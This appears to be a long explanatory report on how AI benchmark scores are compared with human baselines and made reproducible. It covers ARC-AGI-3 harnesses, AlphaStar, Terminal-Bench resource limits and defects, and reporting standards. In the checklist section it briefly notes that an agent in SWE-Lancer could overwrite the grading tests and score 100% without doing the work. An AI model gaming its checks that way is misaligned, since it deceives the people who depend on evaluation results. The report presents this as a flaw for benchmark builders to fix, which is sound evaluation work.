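Retained reasoning is a general setting that OpenAI's customers use for everything from email to programming. A harness can also be built for one benchmark. ARC Prize, which François Chollet co-founded, distinguishes general settings from benchmark-specific systems and keeps the latter off its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wants scores to reflect the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who designed a system for the task. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1% on a game that was already known.

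Such a harness can greatly change a model's score. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's normal settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% for the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything the model has seen so far, and use it to plan moves.

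Part of that score came from second attempts. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at its extra-high setting, then reran it at the maximum setting on every game where it scored below 80 and kept the better result. The human players had one attempt at each game. A fair comparison would report Sol's first attempts or give people a second attempt too.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* collects results from such systems, most of them self-reported scores on the public games. Three systems from July 2026 scored 99% or more. One of ARC Prize's own entries, which it describes as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scored 95.3% in April. Frontier models had scored below 1% at launch three weeks earlier. But a harness doesn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code tools, scored only 5.2% in May.

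High scores on public games are weak evidence of general ability, since builders can study those games and adjust their harnesses until they win. The ARC Prize competition is a stricter test because its final ranking uses games the entrants have never seen. Faisal reported that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open-weight model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files.

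A harness like Frieder's contains no solutions to the test games, but it contains its designers' ideas about how to explore such games. Its score is therefore good evidence of what the whole system can do, but weaker evidence of what the model would do on a task nobody had prepared it for. One way to apply ARC Prize's distinction is to ask whether a setting or tool would still be used for a spreadsheet task. OpenAI's memory settings would be, but a program for tracking objects on a 64 by 64 grid wouldn't.

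### Comparing the conditions item by item

Conditions other than memory also affect the comparison. The table shows how ARC Prize tested people and how it tests AI systems.

| Condition | People | AI systems in official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Short opening prompt and list of actions, no rules or goal | The same |
| View of the game | Coloured picture | Grid of colour codes, as text |
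| Controls | Buttons and keys | The same actions, as commands |
| Memory | Their own | Chosen notes (standard harness) or earlier reasoning and summaries (provider's) |
| Written notes | No scratch pad | Allowed |
| Code tools | None | Off by default |
| Limit | 30 minutes per game | Five times the human action count per level |
| Pay | At least $115 per session, plus $5 per finished game | None |
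| Attempts | One per game | One run per reasoning setting |
| Earlier exposure | New game, after practice on others | Unpublished game, with a small risk of leaks |

People and models would not have an equal view of the game even if both received the same input. A list of 4,096 colour codes gives a model the exact position of every cell, which a person would have to find by counting. But a person can recognise a wall or a key at a glance, while the model has to work out which codes belong together. Most people would be helpless playing from the codes. ARC Prize gives each side a form it can use, which is sensible, though nobody can say exactly how much either side gains.

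People could remember their earlier thinking but had nothing to write on, while a model with the standard harness can write notes but doesn't retain its earlier reasoning. Letting people use pencil and paper would remove one of these differences, and might matter most on later levels, where players have to combine several rules.

The limits also stop people and models for different styles of play. A person who thinks for a long time between moves can run out of time on a level where a model playing the same way could continue. A model that tries many quick moves reaches its move limit, whereas a person could keep doing this for half an hour.

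The $5 bonus gave people a reason to finish a game but no reason to save moves. OpenAI says the models don't know how they will be scored either. So neither side was trying to minimise the number of moves, which ARC Prize uses to compare them. If people had earned more for shorter solutions, the human baseline would probably have been lower, and Astra might have beaten it on fewer levels.

People probably gained something from practice. ARC Prize says its participants attempted about nine games per session, so by the last game they had some idea of how such games work. In the standard harness, a model can't carry notes from one game to the next. But it may have read about many thousands of games in training.

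Astra's 99.9% with the provider's harness is the best of six runs. The six runs average 98.3%, so reporting only the best one makes little difference. It makes a much larger difference with the standard harness, where the best run is 62.7% and the average is 44.7%. The human baseline is the median among the people who finished a level, not the best of several attempts.

The risk of earlier exposure grows with every test. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain data from the semi-private games, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible over time. It compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to look for signs of leakage, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

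### AlphaStar's camera and its clicks

People had argued about equal conditions years earlier, after DeepMind announced in January 2019 that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. In this strategy game, players build armies and fight in real time, and fog of war hides everything that a player's own units can't see.

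Both sides played under the same fog of war, but a person sees only a small part of the map at a time, through a movable camera, and has to decide where to look. The winning versions of AlphaStar received information about every visible unit on the map at once, so they could manage fights in several places without moving a camera between them. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game. That was one game against a program with only a week of training, so we can't tell from it how much the wider view had helped.

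Speed caused a second dispute. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that it reached well over 1,000 in short bursts during battles, when speed matters most. Many of a human player's actions are also repeated clicks with no effect, while AlphaStar's were precise, so its lower average did not rule out an advantage in speed.

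DeepMind changed the conditions and tested AlphaStar again, as Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). The new version used a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, a limit set with advice from a professional player. A rate of 1,500 actions per minute would produce 125 in the same time. With these restrictions, AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of the players on the official ladder.

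Running the second test settled more than arguing about the first had, but DeepMind had to train new agents for it. Changing the memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 is much easier because the model stays the same.

ARC-AGI-3 avoids AlphaStar's speed problem because nothing happens between moves, so fast reactions don't help. But its score doesn't count thinking, which gives an advantage to whoever can think the most before each move.

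### What the comparison looks like in money and time

Uncounted thinking helps a model most when it can run code, because it can then try out thousands of moves in its own copy of the game. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize tested the model in PRO-LONG, a harness with code tools. For the maze game tu93, Astra wrote three programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the real game.

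ARC Prize defends the action count as a measure of how much experience a player needs. The amount of experience matters when each trial is expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory or on a road. Money and time matter more to whoever is paying.

ARC Prize estimates that it paid people $12.78 per attempted game, or $115 divided by nine games, before bonuses. Its published totals suggest six games per person, not nine, which would make it $19. Either way, many attempts failed. On the public games, people finished 42% of the time, so the cost of one finished game, including the bonus, was:

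$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 = $35

With six games per person, the human cost would be $51 per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game, and it finished nearly all of them. Per game, Astra was seven to ten times as expensive as people, although the figures come from different sets of games.

Specialised harnesses are much cheaper. By July 2026, the community leaderboard listed two systems with reported scores of 99% or more on the 25 public games: baseline1, with 99.0% for $400 ($16 per game), and Retrodict, with 99.9% for $654 ($26 per game). If these figures are right, both systems cost less per finished game than the people who played the same set, though the totals don't include the work of designing the harnesses.

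ARC Prize also offers a comparison that favours people far more. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour it consumes 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $342 per game is about half a million times as much. But this compares the cost of a person's energy with a model's retail price, which also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit. A fair comparison would use the energy consumed by both, or a person's wage and the model's price.

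Time is harder to compare. The median human attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize reports that Astra was 3.66 times as fast with the provider's harness as with the standard one, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved with both, but these ratios don't compare the model with people. Frieder's system allows a rough comparison, because it had nine hours for a whole run. In that time, one person at ARC Prize's stated rate would attempt 54 games, so if the competition used 55 games, the system and the person would have worked at about the same pace. But the system played several games at once, so a single game may have taken it much longer than it takes a person.

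## What must be fixed and published so that others can reproduce a result?

Testers who use the same model, harness and tasks can still get a different score on a different computer. Anthropic saw this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The scores it got on Google's cloud service did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors mostly unrelated to the model.

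### Memory limits

Each attempt runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and share of memory and processing power. The software that manages containers guarantees each one a set amount of memory and shuts it down if it reaches a set limit. Terminal-Bench recommended one amount of memory per task, and Anthropic used it as both the guarantee and the limit. If a task had 2 gigabytes and a program briefly needed 2.1, the attempt ended. The leaderboard's servers tolerated such brief overruns.

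In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic varied the resources in six steps and changed nothing else. The table shows three of the steps.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

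Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly rose, because most of the attempts that no longer crashed failed anyway. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 40% of the time.

With even more resources, the agent could solve tasks in new ways. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4, so attempts that no longer hit an error can explain less than half of the rise. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence each other. Some models start by installing several large data-analysis packages, and under a tight memory limit the container shuts down before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves, which takes far less memory, so the limit determines which approach succeeds.

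Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of computing resources for each task and a separate, higher limit. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met that condition.

That condition is weaker than it sounds, because a noisy experiment can easily miss a real gain of 2 points, which is often the gap between neighbours on a leaderboard. Testers should therefore publish the limit they chose even if it seemed to make no difference. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. The right threshold depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, for example, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

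### Time limits and broken attempts

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic one. With up to 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared, because most of Codex's advantage had been speed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

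Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers applied Anthropic's method to time, memory and processors. They ran the tasks with far more of each than the agents needed, then chose settings that no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. A limit that generous no longer penalizes waste, so readers also need to know what each agent consumed. On their leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

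Testers also have to decide how to count attempts that break down. In an analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues left out about 27% of attempts because of faults such as crashed containers and interrupted connections. Suppose 100 attempts include 27 crashes and 40 successes. The success rate is 40% if crashes count as failures and 55% if the testers leave them out. Attempts that run out of time differ from crashes because the agent may already have finished the work. When the researchers graded the work those agents had left, 11.8% of the attempts passed.

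Some evaluations also omit whole tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 330 of 477 tasks scores 69.2%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.0% to 70.6%. Readers can calculate that range only if the report gives the number of missing tasks.

### Faults in almost a third of the tasks

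Even with the right resources, the tasks themselves may be faulty. People and language models had reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, and testers had searched it for ways to cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of possible defects. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to gather evidence on each task, classify the problem and run the reference solution, while human maintainers decided what to change. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks:

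- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the grading tests disagreed. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions did not mention.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 8 tasks, the time, memory or other resources were too tight.

Some tasks had more than one defect. The AI agents helped narrow the search but were too unreliable to decide alone. Their published accuracy figures imply that they flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and missed eight others that did.

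Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, and five tasks accounted for most of the change. One of them asks for a single file that works as a program in two languages. Its success rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old test had rejected valid solutions. The success rate on a typesetting task fell from 53% to 37% because a broken set-up had let wrong answers pass.

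The order of the agents hardly changed. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings of these 19 agents was 0.958 (95% range 0.881 to 0.979). This implies that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, as they would if 12 agents had each moved two places and the other seven had not moved. No agent moved more than three places.

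An old leaderboard can therefore still distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but it can't determine the order of agents with similar scores. It is much less reliable for absolute claims, such as "this agent can do 60% of these tasks".

A comparison between an agent and people is reliable only if faulty tasks lower both scores by the same proportion. Suppose people can solve 80 of 100 tasks and an agent can solve 60, or 75% of the human score. Ten of the tasks have tests that reject all correct work. If those ten are typical, people lose eight successes and the agent loses six, which leaves scores of 72 and 54, still 75%. But faulty tasks may not be typical, and in Terminal-Bench 19 of the 28 were hard. If people could have solved eight of the ten and the agent only one, the scores are 72 and 59, and the agent appears to reach 82% of the human score. The error goes the other way if the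 ten tasks are typical but experts grade the people's work by reading it and accept correct solutions. People then keep all 80 successes while the agent drops to 54, or 68% of the human score.

### What a version number should tell the reader

Terminal-Bench went through five versions between May 2025 and August 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a page by one of the benchmark's contributors. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks. For version 4.0, the maintainers repaired some and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time. If an agent had solved 25 of the 74 tasks (34%), including those two, removing only those two would lower its score to 23 of 72 (32%), even though the agent had not got any worse.

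The maintainers now number their versions so that readers can tell which scores remain comparable. If the first number changes, testers must rerun the agents, for example because the tasks or memory limits have changed. If only the second number changes, they just have to regrade the agents' work, perhaps because a test was too strict. They can do this only if they have kept what the agents produced. If only the third number changes, the old scores remain valid.

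Two teams that repair the same benchmark can also end up with different benchmarks. Before Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out, the Chinese company Z.ai published its own corrected version of 2.0. Where an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai usually rewrote the instruction to state what the test checked. The makers of version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because they thought that describing the test would give away part of the answer. Both choices are defensible, but a human baseline collected on one version doesn't automatically apply to the other.

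### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Benchmark builders can check for many of these faults before release. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 10 checks on whether solving a task requires the ability being tested, 20 on whether the grades accurately reflect success, and 13 on what the builders report. They applied it to 10 well-known benchmarks. Seven failed task checks, seven failed grading checks, and all 10 had gaps in their reports.

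The errors could raise or lower scores. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the grading tests were in a password-protected archive. An agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer's screen, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered a leading agent's measured success on the browser tasks by 28 points.

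Several checks concern chance. Benchmark builders should make tasks hard to pass by guessing, use tests that give the same result every time, and publish a measure of statistical uncertainty. They should also report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, to show how many points an agent can get without solving the tasks. Of the ten benchmarks, one reported statistical uncertainty and one reported a trivial agent. Six had a non-AI baseline, usually a human one.

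The checklist is much weaker on human comparison. It covers whether a report includes a human baseline but not who the people were. The researchers' example of a good report passes this check with a human baseline of 92.96%, scored by "a SQL expert". No check deals with luck from hidden information either, so ARC-AGI-3's launch baseline could have passed too.

### What to report about the people

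*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, fills much of that gap. Under this standard, a report should state the number of participants, their qualifications, and anything in the recruitment that could bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. It should also give the human results with a measure of uncertainty, list any important differences between the test people took and the one the AI took, and explain how the testers got people to perform at their best. If there is no human baseline, the report should say why and offer another point of comparison.

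The standard illustrates these items with invented results. In one, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% range of 51.7% to 72.3%. In another, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a range of 42.1% to 52.5%. If both came from the same test, the two ranges would overlap slightly, and a reader might conclude that the difference could be chance. But the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two uncertainties:

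14.7 ± √(10.3² + 5.2²) = 14.7 ± 11.5 points

The experts' lead is therefore between about 3 and 26 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the human baseline. Even if testers ran the model enough times to eliminate the uncertainty in its score, the lead would still be uncertain by 10.3 points either way, and only testing more experts would reduce that.

ARC Prize meets several of these requirements for ARC-AGI-3. It has published the place, the pay, the instructions and the number of players for each public game. But its results table gives no uncertainty for the human figures. According to the study announcement, participants varied in age, education, income and type of job, but it doesn't give the number in each group.

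### Open replays and private games

ARC Prize has gone further than most by releasing step-by-step replays of all 342 human plays of its 25 public games. Outsiders can recalculate each baseline, count the people who dropped out and look for levels where a hidden fork split the players into two groups. They can also run any model on the same games and score it with the published rule.

ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games private, and the official scores come entirely from private games. Outsiders therefore can't rerun an official test, recalculate its human baselines or see how many people finished. They also can't check whether a private level contains the kind of luck that ARC Prize reported in a public one. ARC Prize states that at least two people beat every game, but outsiders can't verify this for the 110 private games.

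Keeping games secret is justified because models can memorise published ones or look up their solutions. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that scores on public programming tasks fell by as much as 9.1 points when agents could no longer look up the published fixes. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend both open data and a private test set. A benchmark can have both only by dividing its tasks into public and private sets, as ARC Prize has done.

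ARC Prize could still publish more about the private games without giving away the solutions. A list of each player's action count on each level, without pictures or moves, would let outsiders check the medians, the drop-out rates and the spread of results. It would reveal little beyond the approximate length of each level. When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM* recommends showing them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

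A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would also help because almost any change to the file changes the code. Buchanan and colleagues recommend using one to fix every task in a release. If ARC Prize published fingerprints of its private games now and the games themselves once it retires them, outsiders could confirm that nobody had altered the games in the meantime.

### A reporting record

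*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or maximum output length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually no other party's result to compare it with.

Recording the settings needn't be much work. The command that Terminal-Bench gives its users specifies the benchmark version (4.1.0), the service that supplies the containers, the harness, the model and the number of attempts per task. It doesn't specify the harness version, though, so the same command could use different software a year later.

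The record below is for an imaginary benchmark called Depot. The player steers a robot through an unfamiliar warehouse to find a parcel on an unmarked shelf.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Depot 2.1.0, all 30 levels, with a fingerprint of each |
| Seeds | 10 layouts per level, the same for people and the agent; seed list public since the end of testing |
| Model | Exact version, test dates, temperature and reasoning setting |
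| Harness | Name, version and full prompt; keeps the model's reasoning between moves; no code tools |
| Resources | 4 GB of memory guaranteed, shutdown at 12 GB; 8 hours per play; total tokens and cost |
| Runs | 3 per layout, 900 plays in total |
| Human sample | 120 adults from one city, recruited through newspaper advertisements; 10 levels each, one attempt per level, 1,200 plays in total; fixed fee plus a bonus for finishing in few actions |
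| Differences between the tests | People saw a picture, the agent a grid of text; people had a two-hour session |
| Failures | 200 actions for any unfinished play, including when a player gives up; 18 agent plays repeated after server crashes |
| Scoring rule | Average human actions divided by average agent actions, over all plays |
| Results | People finished 70% of plays and the agent 80%; score 97% (95% range 86% to 109%) |
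| Raw results | Every action in all 2,100 plays, with the seed, an anonymous player number and the reason the play ended; logs of the 18 crashes |

With the raw results, a reader can check the score. People who finished took 80 actions on average, and the agent took 100 when it finished:

people: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 200 = 116 actions

agent: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 actions

score: 116 / 120 = 97%

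The reader can also try other scoring rules. If only finished plays count, the score is 80/100, or 80%. If an unfinished play counts as 400 actions instead of 200, people average 176 actions and the agent 160, and the score is 110%. Depending on the rule, the same 2,100 plays can put the agent well below people, level with them or ahead of them. None of these percentages alone shows that the agent finishes more often than people but needs more actions when it does.
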